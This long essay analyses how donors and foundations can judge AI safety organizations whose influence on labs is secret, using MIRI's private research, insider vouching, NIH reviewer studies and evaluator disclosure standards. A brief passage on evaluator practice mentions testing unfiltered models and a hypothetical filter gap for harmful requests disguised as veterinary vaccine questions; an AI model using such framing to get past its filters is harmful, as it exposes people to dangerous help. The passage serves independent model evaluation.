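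The threshold depends heavily on what an organization has to lose. An established organization whose donors talk to one another might lose far more than one grant. A new two-person group with no other donors might lose only $250,000, which would make the threshold 67%. Random checks at a single rate would therefore deter large organizations more easily than small ones, though small ones may be just as likely to exaggerate.

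The formula also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If checks catch only half of false claims, the funder has to check twice as often, which is 40% of the time in the main example. Checks on influence will often miss false claims, because a lab's emails may show that it followed an adviser's recommendation but will rarely show whether it would have made the change anyway.

An honest organization can also fail a check, perhaps because the employee who took its advice has left the lab. If one in ten checks of honest organizations fails this way and the funder checks 20% of claims, an honest organization expects about $450,000 from its claim instead of $500,000, so it should still make the claim. The $2 million loss for failing a check is a greater worry. It is reasonable for a lie but harsh for an honest mistake, and a checker may be unable to tell the two apart. Organizations that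 fear being punished for a mistake might stop making true claims, which would reduce the value of the claims that remain.

Grossman's work on warranties suggests that organizations could volunteer for checks. A seller who can't prove quality can promise to pay if something observable goes wrong. A doctor can guarantee that an illness won't return, and a lawyer can charge much less after losing a case. Grossman showed that under his assumptions buyers would conclude that any seller who offered less than a full warranty had a poor product. A safety organization might similarly agree to return a grant if a later check failed to support its claim. Once checks are frequent enough, an organization with real influence would readily accept these terms, while one that was bluffing would lose money on average. Refusal would then be informative, as silence is in the apple market.

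An NDA weakens this inference in two ways. It may forbid the check, so that even an honest organization has to refuse. It can also break Grossman's assumption that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product. If the grant depends on a lab's eventual confirmation, an honest organization could lose the money because the lab never replied.

### Three rules for uncheckable claims

A funder who can't check a claim of influence can ignore it, accept it, or discount it by the chance that it is false. Donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that kept much of its research private from 2018, faced a similar choice. The table applies each rule to the middle case, in which 40% of the organizations without influence claim to have it. It assumes a $500,000 grant for proven influence, and all the figures are illustrative.

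| Rule | What the funder pays | What goes to organizations without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the claim and pay only for proof | $60 million to 120 organizations | Nothing |
| Accept the claim as if it were proof | $272 million to 544 organizations | $140 million |
| Discount the claim to 34% of a full grant | $132 million to 544 organizations | About $48 million |

A funder that ignores uncheckable claims of influence wastes no money on them and gives nobody a reason to bluff, but it also funds none of the 180 organizations whose contracts silence them, which make up 60% of the organizations with influence. Some of these might switch to work they can publish. Others might bargain harder with labs for the right to tell donors what happened, which would be a benefit, but the labs would lose advisers if the bargaining failed.

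A funder can ignore the claim without concluding that the organization has no influence. In this example, ignoring it leaves the estimate at 20%. A funder who lowers the estimate to zero is treating the organization as if it were free to share evidence of its influence but had none.

Accepting the claim helps the 144 barred organizations that make it, at least at first. It hurts the funder and its donors, because just over half the money goes to organizations without influence. The 36 influential organizations that keep strictly quiet still get nothing. Accepting the claim also hurts organizations that made the effort to negotiate the right to publish, because their proof gets them no more funding than someone else's assertion. Eventually it hurts the honest claimants too, when the funder notices what has happened and stops believing anyone.

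Discounting spreads the error more evenly. Each of the 424 claimants gets about $170,000, for a total of $72 million. The 144 honest ones would have received that whole amount if the funder could have identified them, but they collect only a third of it. How much an honest organization loses depends on how often other organizations bluff, which it can't control. An honest organization could escape the discount only if it had a trusted insider to vouch for it.

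The rule also requires the funder to guess how many organizations bluff. A funder who thinks the figure is 10% when it is 40% will pay each claimant about $336,000, twice what the claim is worth. Some funders can't use the rule in its simple form, because a third of a grant may not pay for a project that needs two full-time researchers. They have to decide whether to give the whole amount, and may reasonably do so if the hidden influence would be worth at least three times as much as influence another group can prove. That calculation should not rely on the organization's own estimate of how important its secret success was, because organizations could then get larger grants by exaggerating.

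Discounting works better when the funder can also check claims. Cutting the grant from $500,000 to $170,000 makes a false claim unprofitable once the chance of a check exceeds about 8%, instead of 20%. If checks then cut false claims to the 10% level, perhaps leaving mostly honest mistakes, the funder could raise the discounted grant to $336,000, which would raise the threshold to about 14%. Checking 15% of the 214 remaining claims would take 32 checks, and every honest claimant, checked or not, would receive about twice the earlier $170,000.

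## How funders judged secret work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best documented example of people paying for AI safety work they could not see. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private, and in 2020 it announced that its main private project had largely failed. Readers can therefore compare the reasons funders gave at the time with what MIRI later reported.

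MIRI hid research rather than influence on a lab. Because it chose the secrecy itself, it could have shown its notes to any funder it trusted, while an organization under an NDA would need the lab's consent. But MIRI's donors faced much the same problem as donors to an organization that can't discuss its advice to a lab. Both had to judge the hidden work from whatever else they knew about the organization.

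### The policy of November 2018

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told supporters in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) that under a new policy most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. MIRI's main project was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains nearly all modern AI systems. MIRI wanted a method whose workings people could understand from the start.

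Soares worried that an insight into making AI controllable might also help someone make it more powerful. He noted that probability theory was central to discovering the methods that can sort pictures of cats, though it can't sort them by itself. MIRI's researchers knew of this risk and avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped outsiders very little.

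He acknowledged that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether MIRI's work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to bear the full consequences, and thought it could do so partly because money had become less of a constraint. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision was useful, at least because it would show the field what such a policy leads to.

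Within days, MIRI was asking the public for donations. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). These figures don't show whether the secrecy put donors off. Donors could see MIRI's budget, its hiring progress, and the research it still published.

MIRI described some of that published research as small compared with two forthcoming papers. One, by Soares, was on the "tiling agents" problem of how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons the way it does. Soares had solved the original version while working mainly on the new research, so the paper would have given donors a rare example of what that work could produce.

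MIRI told donors in its *2018 in review* (May 2019) that 2018 had been "a great year" and that research had "continued apace".

### Larks's dilemma

A reviewer who writes under the name Larks has published a yearly comparison of AI safety organizations for donors since 2016. His basic method is to compare each organization's output for the year with its budget. In December 2018, a month after Soares's announcement, he found that MIRI had published little that year beyond a few pieces, and he didn't know how to rate it.

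Larks wrote that if donors give money to people who say "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", charlatans can take advantage of them. If donors refuse, researchers have a reason to reveal dangerous ideas to get funded. Larks thought MIRI was in just the sort of situation that might call for extreme secrecy. But he also thought the researchers might have worse reasons for silence, such as having produced nothing worth publishing, enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets, or hiding something bad.

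Larks considered three remedies. Donors could rely on researchers of impeccable honesty whose moral code they understood, but he didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, met that standard. Large donors could become insiders, read the secret work and endorse it so that small donors could follow their lead. He knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Finally, he hoped employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas.

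He had given to MIRI for many years, but in 2018 he decided that he could not do so "in good faith" because of its lack of disclosure. He added that MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose work he could read. He published his decision in a simple letter code so that readers could make up their own minds first.

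Larks raised the same objection in his 2019 review. In 2021, after MIRI had wound down the project, he wrote that the failure hardly changed his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given it much credit for the secret research. This kept him from overrating a project that failed, but it would also have led him to undervalue MIRI if the project had been succeeding.

### Whether donors had ever judged the papers

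One reader who had long endorsed donating to MIRI replied to the 2019 review that the secrecy changed less than Larks supposed. Even when MIRI published freely, the reader had found most of its papers confusing, and the papers had rarely affected the reader's opinion. That opinion depended on whether MIRI's leaders thought clearly about the problem, which the reader judged from their general writing and their early recognition of the danger of AI.

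According to this reader, outsiders had done little to check MIRI's research before 2018 either. Most academics and companies took no interest in it. The few outsiders who engaged with it mostly couldn't see why it would work, and they were unlikely to prove that it wouldn't. The reader also doubted that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results, because it had spent almost six months deciding whether to release a result it did have. That result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

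Someone else objected that at least one funder had checked. Open Philanthropy had asked people to evaluate MIRI's research and, as this person remembered it, made a substantial grant because they liked the logical induction paper. The first reader agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of the work before that paper. This weakens the case for judging only the leaders, because the leaders hadn't changed when the funder changed its mind after seeing a result.

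The first reader still wanted some evidence from MIRI, including a few clear results such as the tiling agents paper. Without honest yearly reports, the reader feared being "unpleasantly blindsided" by an announcement that MIRI had spent years realizing the research was doomed.

Donors also have to rely on their trust in a safety organization's leaders when the organization can't describe its influence on a lab. The leaders' good judgment may be a weaker guide here than it was at MIRI, because a lab can ignore an adviser with excellent judgment. MIRI's researchers could make progress without anyone else acting on their ideas.

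### How the larger funders decided

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was MIRI's largest funder, and its process somewhat resembled Larks's panel of insiders. For several of its biggest grantees, it used a committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers instead of relying on a single program officer's recommendation. The members read and discussed materials the grantees had submitted, then voted on how to divide a set budget among the organizations. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant.

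It's unclear whether any committee member read MIRI's private research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains only that the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups and that the committee's combined judgment had set the amount. The foundation made that grant three months after Soares announced the policy, so the past write-ups could not have taken the policy into account. Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same explanation in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large, and neither explanation mentions the private research.

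According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy's new grant and the rest of its previous one came to $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget. A small donor could easily have assumed that a foundation paying so much had investigated MIRI thoroughly. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, Open Philanthropy cautioned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations of organizations such as MIRI were deeper than they were. It also admitted that it was providing less oversight and vetting than it would ideally like.

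Open Philanthropy's support did give other grantmakers confidence in MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations, gave MIRI $50,000 in 2019. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grant in the fund's *April 2019* report (2019), listed the many funders he trusted, including Open Philanthropy, as one reason for confidence in MIRI. If those funders were also relying on one another, their number would add little evidence.

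Habryka's other reasons included MIRI's record and the integrity of its staff, who had worked on AI safety when it brought neither money nor status. He concluded that they would often be right even when he couldn't understand what they were doing. Larks was unwilling to extend similar trust.

A year later, his colleague Helen Toner wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) that MIRI was challenging to evaluate, partly because it kept much of its research private. She recommended $100,000 anyway, citing the team's track record, some strong recent hires and the acceptance of a decision theory paper by *The Journal of Philosophy*. But MIRI had presented that paper at a workshop in 2017, before it adopted its secrecy policy. The acceptance was evidence that MIRI had able researchers, but not that the secret project was going well.

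| Who decided | Given to MIRI | Main basis | What it could show about the secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2018 | Nothing, after years of giving | Published output | Nothing, so he gave it little credit |
| Habryka, for the Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | $50,000 | Trust in the staff, past results, other funders | That the staff probably believed in it |
| Open Philanthropy, 2019 | $2,652,500 | Averaged votes of a committee | Unknown, since the committee's reasons are not public |
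| Toner, for the Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | $100,000 | Track record, hires, a journal's verdict | That the team was capable of good work |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | $7,703,750 | Averaged votes of a committee | Unknown, for the same reason |

Larks stopped giving largely because of the secrecy, but neither of the two grantmaking organizations in the table reported reducing a grant for that reason. Habryka kept his grant small because MIRI's finances were solid. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another funder, gave $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected, but MIRI didn't explain the difference. There is no clear example here of a funder compromising by giving less to account for work it couldn't see.

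### How the secret research turned out

In a December 2019 fundraising post (MIRI, 2019), Soares reported that progress had been steady but slower than expected, and that he was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion. He still expected exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI asked for $1 million in the post and planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

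A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope for the project to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, too hard a problem or a wrong theory. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the work, while others were leaving. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case once its plans were firmer.

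Donors could have noticed trouble about a year earlier. Larks gave little weight to MIRI's gloomier report in 2019 because he thought differences between organizations' self-assessments mostly reflected how much each liked to promote itself. That reasoning applies better to comparisons between organizations than to changes in one organization's reports, and MIRI's had gone from "a great year" to disappointment in seven months.

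Funders could also check on the two papers that MIRI had called forthcoming in 2018. One, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, came out in 2019 under a new title. The other, Soares's tiling agents paper, was not among the work MIRI highlighted in December 2019 or December 2020. Soares had warned that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers, so the delay proved little by itself. But donors still lacked the only result they had been told to expect from his period of secret work.

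Even a donor who noticed both clues would have learned only that the project was slow. Soares still thought it was on a productive track in December 2019. Outside experts who could see the work might have been more doubtful, and he had accepted from the start that secrecy would deprive MIRI of useful scientific feedback. If the theory was wrong, outside readers might have found the flaw sooner, but they would have made less difference if MIRI was simply working too slowly.

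The failure doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy was wrong to fund the research. Soares had called it "blue sky" work in 2018, and a funder that backs long shots expects most of them to fail. But donors can't tell whether this one was worth backing, because MIRI announced the result without publishing the research. Larks's suspicion that a group might fool itself about its exciting secrets remains as hard to test as it was in 2018.

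MIRI did not need anyone's permission to tell its donors that the project had failed. It already had most of its next year's funding from Open Philanthropy, which probably made the admission easier. An adviser under an NDA may not be free to tell its donors that a lab rejected its advice.

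## Private vouching and whether it favors the well connected

Larks thought large donors could read MIRI's secret research and endorse it for everyone else. When the secret is a change inside a frontier lab, the people who could vouch for it are mostly the lab's own staff and the few outsiders they confide in. They would do so by privately assuring a funder that a claim the funder can't check is true. Their assurance may be the best evidence a funder can get, but only some organizations know anyone who can give it.

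### How a claim reaches a funder privately

Suppose a small organization tells a foundation that it persuaded a lab to monitor its AI agents more closely, and that its contract forbids it to say more. The foundation's program officer asks who could confirm this, and the organization suggests a researcher at the lab. When the officer calls her, she says the organization made a real difference. She probably can't go further, because she owes her employer confidentiality too. The officer writes that a lab source confirmed the claim, and the board members who read this don't learn who the source was or what she had seen.

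The claim may get stronger as people repeat it. The researcher may know only that the organization argued for more monitoring and that the lab later adopted it. If her managers had already decided to do so, she might not have heard. By the time the board votes, "made a real difference" can easily have become "changed the lab's policy".

In a closed briefing, the organization shows a few large funders its memos and the lab's replies and asks them to keep quiet. Funders learn more this way than from someone else's vouching. But OpenAI's published supplier wording makes no exception for donors, so an organization that signed it would need the company's consent. Briefings therefore suit organizations that chose to be discreet more than those bound by contract. A funder who attends has seen evidence and no longer needs someone to vouch for the organization, and can then vouch for it to funders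 who weren't invited.

The third route is through advisers whom funders appoint to judge applications. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn, a major donor, created the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) largely so that other people would direct his giving. He wanted to talk to people without constantly wondering whether they were trying to raise money from him.

*SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides on grants. For each round, the funders agree on six "recommenders", who read the applications. The recommenders and funders then hold a series of meetings, using an app that simulates how the money would be divided, and the funders have the final say. A commenter who had been involved explained an earlier round in *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*. Each recommender estimated how much good additional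 money would do at each organization, then adjusted the estimates after discussion. The funders entered similar estimates of how far to defer to each recommender. For 2026, the fund planned to give out $10 million to $20 million in its main track, again with six recommenders.

One recommender's private knowledge can therefore affect a grant by changing that recommender's own estimates, persuading the other five, or leading funders to defer more to someone they believe is well informed.

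Recommenders also have practical reasons to rely on people they trust. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he used rules of thumb. To assess the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, he asked a trusted source with experience in the UK government, who praised it and mentioned some good things it had helped with. Despite this praise, he gave the think tank his lowest confidence rating, partly because it needed a lot of money and its policy proposals seemed too moderate.

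Mowshowitz gives ordinary donors similar advice. He tells them to use their local knowledge, because a donor who knows an organization well can give it both money and "social proof", a signal to others that it deserves support. He also tells them to compare notes with people they trust instead of each doing all the research alone. He says this applies especially to AI lab employees, apparently meaning those about to become donors.

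### What an insider's word is worth

Suppose two organizations both claim influence they can't describe. Neither can prove it, so the funder starts by giving each about a 20% chance of having influence, the estimate based on silence alone in the earlier example of 880 silent organizations. That is odds of 180 to 700, or 0.257.

The first organization knows an insider. Suppose she would vouch for 80% of the influential organizations she knows and, by mistake or out of kindness, for 20% of the others. Her word is then four times as likely if the organization has influence, so it multiplies the odds by four:

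0.257 × 4 = 1.03, and 1.03 / (1 + 1.03) = 51%.

The second organization knows nobody who can speak for it, and stays at 20%. The two may have done equally good work.

The same arithmetic gives very different results depending on how the funder came to hear from the insider. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the funder hears | Odds multiplied by | Chance of real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no insider to ask | 1 | 20% |
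| An insider the funder asked vouches | 4 | 51% |
| An insider the funder asked won't vouch | 0.25 | 6% |
| One insider vouches, whom the organization picked from five | 1.5 | 28% |
| Three people vouch, all repeating one insider | 4 | 51% |
| Three insiders vouch independently | 64 | 94% |

The fourth row matters most for well-connected organizations. If an organization without influence has five contacts at a lab, each with a 20% chance of vouching for it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. An influential organization will almost certainly find one. So when an organization has many friends at a lab, one favorable insider is only weak evidence of influence. A funder should ask how many people could have spoken about the work, and preferably choose which of them to call.

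Having an insider the funder can ask doesn't help an organization on average, provided the funder notices when the insider declines to vouch. The funder's estimate rises to 51% for some connected organizations and falls to 6% for others. In practice, organizations rarely refer funders to insiders who will decline, so funders mostly hear good references.

Even a funder who notices everything will favor connected organizations if it requires a minimum level of confidence. Suppose 100 of the 880 silent organizations have an insider whom the funder can ask, and the funder supports only those with at least a 40% chance of influence. About 20 of the 100 have influence, and the insiders vouch for 16 of those and for 16 of the other 80. The funder supports these 32 organizations, half of them influential, whereas 32 chosen at random would have included only six or seven influential ones. The funder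 has acted reasonably, but the 780 organizations with no insider get no support because each has only about a 20% chance of influence, even though about 160 of them are influential.

However, the right estimate for those 780 may be somewhat below 20%. An organization that changed a lab's plans must have dealt with someone there, so having no contact counts against its claim. The lack of a contact is weaker evidence if the person it dealt with has left the lab, or if its contract forbids it to reveal the relationship.

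### When several vouchers have one source

The funder hears the same three endorsements in the last two rows of the table but should draw very different conclusions from them. For example, a lab employee might tell a recommender that an organization's advice worked, and the recommender might tell a foundation, which tells a wealthy donor. A second donor who asks all three hears three confirmations, but only the employee had firsthand knowledge. If the second donor mistakes all three for independent insiders and multiplies a $500,000 grant by the estimated probability of influence, the donor will give about $470,000 when $255,000 was justified.

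The obvious precaution of asking each voucher how they know may fail, because vouchers may have promised not to say. Naming the source could identify the lab or get the employee fired. Confidentiality thus creates the need for vouching and makes it harder to notice that several vouchers are repeating each other.

Mowshowitz argues for using local knowledge partly because it avoids information cascades, in which people copy one another's judgments until a popular view rests on very little evidence. Comparing notes can also start a cascade if people share conclusions without saying what they are based on. SFF's recommenders discuss their estimates before the end of a round, so a funder shouldn't treat agreement among the six as six separate findings. The discussion may still improve the estimates, for instance when one recommender knows that a claimed success never happened.

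*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects competing for more than $300,000 in awards. Evaluators were randomly shown either higher or lower scores from others, and they were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. If recommenders behave the same way, one doubter in the meeting could hurt an organization more than one friend could help it. An organization bound by a confidentiality agreement would be especially vulnerable, because a recommender who wanted to defend it would have no details to answer the doubts with.

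### Whether insiders know more or are just kinder

Vouching makes sense if insiders know things that outsiders can't learn, but it misleads if they are mostly being kind to people they like. Economists have measured both effects in medical research, where scientists who decide on grants often know the applicants' work well.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), economist Danielle Li studied 93,558 applications submitted between 1992 and 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of working scientists scored the applications, and NIH funded about a quarter. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

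Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers, and looked at whether those cited by more permanent committee members did better. Permanent members served for four years and had more influence than temporary members, but their qualifications were similar. Simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have been misleading, because better scientists get cited more.

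She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, so she found the papers each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured quality by the citations those papers later received.

Li attributed differences to bias if related applicants did better whatever their quality, and to expertise if committees judged quality more accurately among related applicants. She found both. Each additional permanent member related to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. On a 25% chance, that is less than one percentage point. Li also estimated that the correlation measuring how well informed reviewers were was over 50% higher for related applicants.

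Li calculated that if committees had treated related applicants as strangers, the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by two to three percent. Li concluded in the journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

This weakly supports listening to insiders. NIH reviewers have a full application to judge, so a reviewer's personal knowledge adds only a little. A funder who hears a claim that can't be checked has almost no other evidence, so an insider could add much more. The insider's bias would also matter more, because the funder has no committee of dozens to outvote the insider.

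Li's theoretical model, adapted from Crawford and Sobel's work on cheap talk, shows how much bias a funder can tolerate. An impartial adviser recommends any applicant whose expected quality exceeds U, the value of what the money would achieve elsewhere. An adviser who favors an applicant lowers that threshold to U − B, where B is the adviser's personal benefit from seeing that applicant funded.

Suppose an organization's influence is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1 million, the insider knows the true value, and the grant money would do $600,000 worth of good elsewhere. An impartial insider would vouch for organizations worth more than $600,000, which are worth $800,000 on average. If she values a friend's grant at $100,000 more than it is worth to the funder, she vouches for organizations worth more than $500,000. These average $750,000, so the funder should still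 listen. If she adds $400,000, she vouches for anything worth more than $200,000, the average falls to $600,000, and the funder gains nothing by following her recommendation. In Li's model, committees stop listening to advisers whose bias passes such a point.

So friendly insiders can be useful, but the funder has to know roughly how friendly they are. Mowshowitz's first choice among all the charities in his guide is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, but he also discloses that he has known its people for a long time and sits on the board of an organization with lingering ties to it. A program officer who hears a similar opinion third-hand probably won't hear about the friendship.

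### An experiment in which close experts were harsher

Li's reviewers favored people whose work they knew. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite in an experiment at an American medical school. They ran a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, with a $2,500 prize for each of the 12 best entries. They recruited 142 of the school's accomplished researchers to judge 150 entries. Each judge scored 15 randomly assigned entries from 1 to 10, for 2,130 scores in total. The judges didn't know who had written the entries, the entrants didn't know who was judging, and the judges worked alone.

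Boudreau and colleagues measured how closely each entry matched a judge's field by comparing the entry's standard subject keywords with those of the judge's publications. The closest judges scored entries about one point lower than the most distant judges did. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest judges saw more of the flaws, and also found signs that they were better at telling the strongest entries apart. If only the closest judges' scores had counted, the average entry would have moved by almost 32 places in the ranking of 150.

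The judges also gave lower scores to the most novel ideas. An insider asked to vouch for an organization may likewise find an unusual way of influencing labs less plausible than the way her own team works. For example, an organization that advises a lab's investors or insurers may have changed the lab's plans without any of the safety staff noticing, and they might sincerely tell a funder that the organization had achieved nothing.

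The two studies may be compatible. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications in committee. If so, expertise in a subject makes people more critical, while knowing who would benefit may make them more generous. A lab employee who takes a call about an organization she has worked with has the expertise, but she also knows whom she is helping. Her situation is closer to that of Li's reviewers, though more private, since nobody records her assessment and no other reviewer hears it.

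A funder could make an insider's assessment somewhat stricter, and so closer to a blind judge's, by asking for facts before opinions. An insider who wants to be kind will find it harder to shade the answer to "Which plan changed, and when?" than to "Are they good?", though the insider's own confidentiality duties may prevent an answer to the first question.

Medical grants differ from hidden influence in other ways. Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, and Boudreau and colleagues measured how much a reviewer's subject overlapped with the proposal's, but neither study measured friendship. Li could also look up each application's later citations, while most hidden influence produces no public result that would show whether the person vouching was right. So lab employees and their funders may never learn how often the employees' endorsements were mistaken. Li found large and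 lasting differences in how well NIH's committees chose, and insiders probably differ at least as much, but funders have no comparable record to show which insiders to trust.

NIH also assigns every application it accepts for review to a committee of scientists, while the 780 unconnected organizations in the example had no reviewer with inside knowledge, friendly or unfriendly. Li's finding that close reviewers improve decisions supports having some, but it can't show what happens when only a few applicants get one.

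### Who gets left out

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses personal judgment even before its recommenders meet. It gives about 40 people, called Speculators, a combined budget of about $20 million to make quick grants, and an applicant must win one of these grants to be guaranteed a place in a full round. A newcomer has many more chances to find a supporter among about 40 Speculators than with a single program officer. But an organization whose best work is secret needs at least one Speculator to believe its claims without evidence, which is easier if one of them already knows its staff.

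Funders also have a legitimate reason to count connections in an organization's favor, since influence usually requires access. In judging policy groups, Mowshowitz especially wants to rely on people who have shown they can build and use connections, because he finds it so hard to tell what works otherwise. But connections then count twice, first as a means of influencing a lab and again as a source of people who can vouch for that influence. A researcher in Nairobi who changed a lab's safety policy with one well-argued email would do badly on both counts.

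Li has described how a closed circle can discourage people from entering a field. In *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, a 2017 interview for the American Economic Association, she imagined a college student from a minority or a rural institution who looks at a "clubby" science and decides not to join. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, a summary of Li's early work, Li also asks whether researchers already in a field will put as much effort into good research or a good application if they expect bias against them. Safety organizations could respond by spending less time on advice and more on getting to know people who can vouch for them. Some of that would help their work, since advisers need contacts, but socializing with program officers wouldn't make models safer.

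Small donors are even worse off. A lab employee may take a call from a foundation that is considering a $2 million grant, but she is unlikely to take 200 calls from people who want to give $500 each. Those donors get at most a public sentence with the details removed, like Mowshowitz's line about the Effective Institutions Project, which Longterm Wiki attributed to the wrong organization. Small donors can copy a large funder they trust, and often should, since the funder may have learned something. But if other funders then treat these small donations as further evidence of quality, they are counting the same phone call many times.

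### Lab employees as donors, and METR's refusal

Lab employees can also back their opinions with their own money. Mowshowitz expects employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to give a large amount soon, as they become able to sell their shares and donate through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Other funders could reasonably give such gifts more weight than a friendly phone call, because an engineer who gives $50,000 to an organization that advises her lab gives up money she could have spent elsewhere.

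METR tells donors that it can't accept money given "by or at the direction of" frontier lab employees, wording that appears to cover donor-advised funds too. METR says its highest priority is accurate and impartial assessments of companies. An employee's wealth may depend on the value of the lab's shares, which a damning METR report could reduce. Even if such donors never tried to influence a report, readers would have reason to question a favorable one, or a harsh report on one lab if a competitor's employees had paid for it.

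The drawback of METR's rule is that it excludes some of the few donors who might know whether METR has influence. For example, an Anthropic employee who worked on the company's response to METR's 2025 questions about training would know whether colleagues were already looking into the problem. The rule bars that employee from donating but allows a foundation to, even though the foundation has to infer the answer from METR's account.

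METR probably loses little information this way, though. An employee can still tell other donors what she thinks of METR, within the limits of her own confidentiality agreement, and other funders don't see most private gifts. The Future Matters survey of donors suggested that working at a lab doesn't guarantee inside knowledge. Most employees of a large company never see its dealings with outside testers.

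METR can also afford the rule because it is well funded. A two-person group that applied it might lose its main donors. If lab employees give most of their money to groups without such a rule, the organizations with the most friends inside labs will gain both endorsements and donations from them. METR's stated rule for donors mentions employees but not former employees, who may know just as much and still own shares. Extending the rule to them would protect METR's independence more, but would also exclude more people with direct knowledge.

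### What it would take to measure the effect

Li's figures can't show how much vouching affects AI safety funding, because NIH's reviewers are not lab insiders and its applicants' results are mostly public. But SFF gets separate estimates from each recommender, so its process could produce the kind of data she used. A researcher would need the estimates from before and after the discussions, and a list of which recommenders knew each applicant's staff or had heard private evidence about its work. If recommenders consistently gave more to organizations they knew, that would show a preference, but not whether it came from knowledge or bias.

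To separate the two, the researcher would need a later measure of success to replace Li's citations. Some hidden influence becomes public when an embargo ends or a lab names an adviser. The researcher could check whether organizations with an insider's support turned out to have influenced a lab more often than others that had made the same claim. The sample would be small and skewed toward successes that labs were happy to disclose, but it might show whether an insider's support multiplies the odds by four or by something much closer to one.

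## Ways to check hidden influence without publishing it

Funders would rely less on an insider's word if they had another way to check a claim of influence. Safety organizations can negotiate better confidentiality clauses before they sign. They can also show their evidence to a reviewer who has promised the same secrecy, or record a claim now in a form they can reveal later. Most of these remedies need the lab's consent, and the lab usually gains little by giving it.

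### Clauses that leave room to speak

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI models independently of their developers, wrote a shared standard called AEF-1. METR contributed to it. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and several other groups.

SecureBio, which also helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets each part. It asks labs for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters, so it can measure what the model could do if someone got past them. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It discloses whether it received funding for the work, and it refuses payment that depends on the result. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some danger, it says so in the report.

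Developers see a SecureBio report before publication and may point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes. They have no authority to remove a result just because it makes the model look bad. When SecureBio cuts something, it states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

This is better for readers than an approval right, because the lab has to give a particular kind of reason for removing something. But a finding can be both unfavorable and confidential. If SecureBio found that a filter missed dangerous requests phrased as questions about veterinary vaccines, the lab could fairly call that a security risk, and it would also want the finding removed because it was unfavorable. SecureBio doesn't mention anyone who would settle the dispute.

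It's also unclear how SecureBio's rule fits the labs' own contracts. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 require OpenAI's written approval before publication and don't limit its grounds for refusal. A funder could ask whether SecureBio negotiated better terms or its rule depends on OpenAI choosing not to refuse.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has suggested that evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous details, such as test questions about chemical weapons, according to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Evaluators could still publish most claims of influence under this approach. For example, "We told the lab that its filter missed a class of requests, and it retrained the filter in April" contains nothing an attacker could use.

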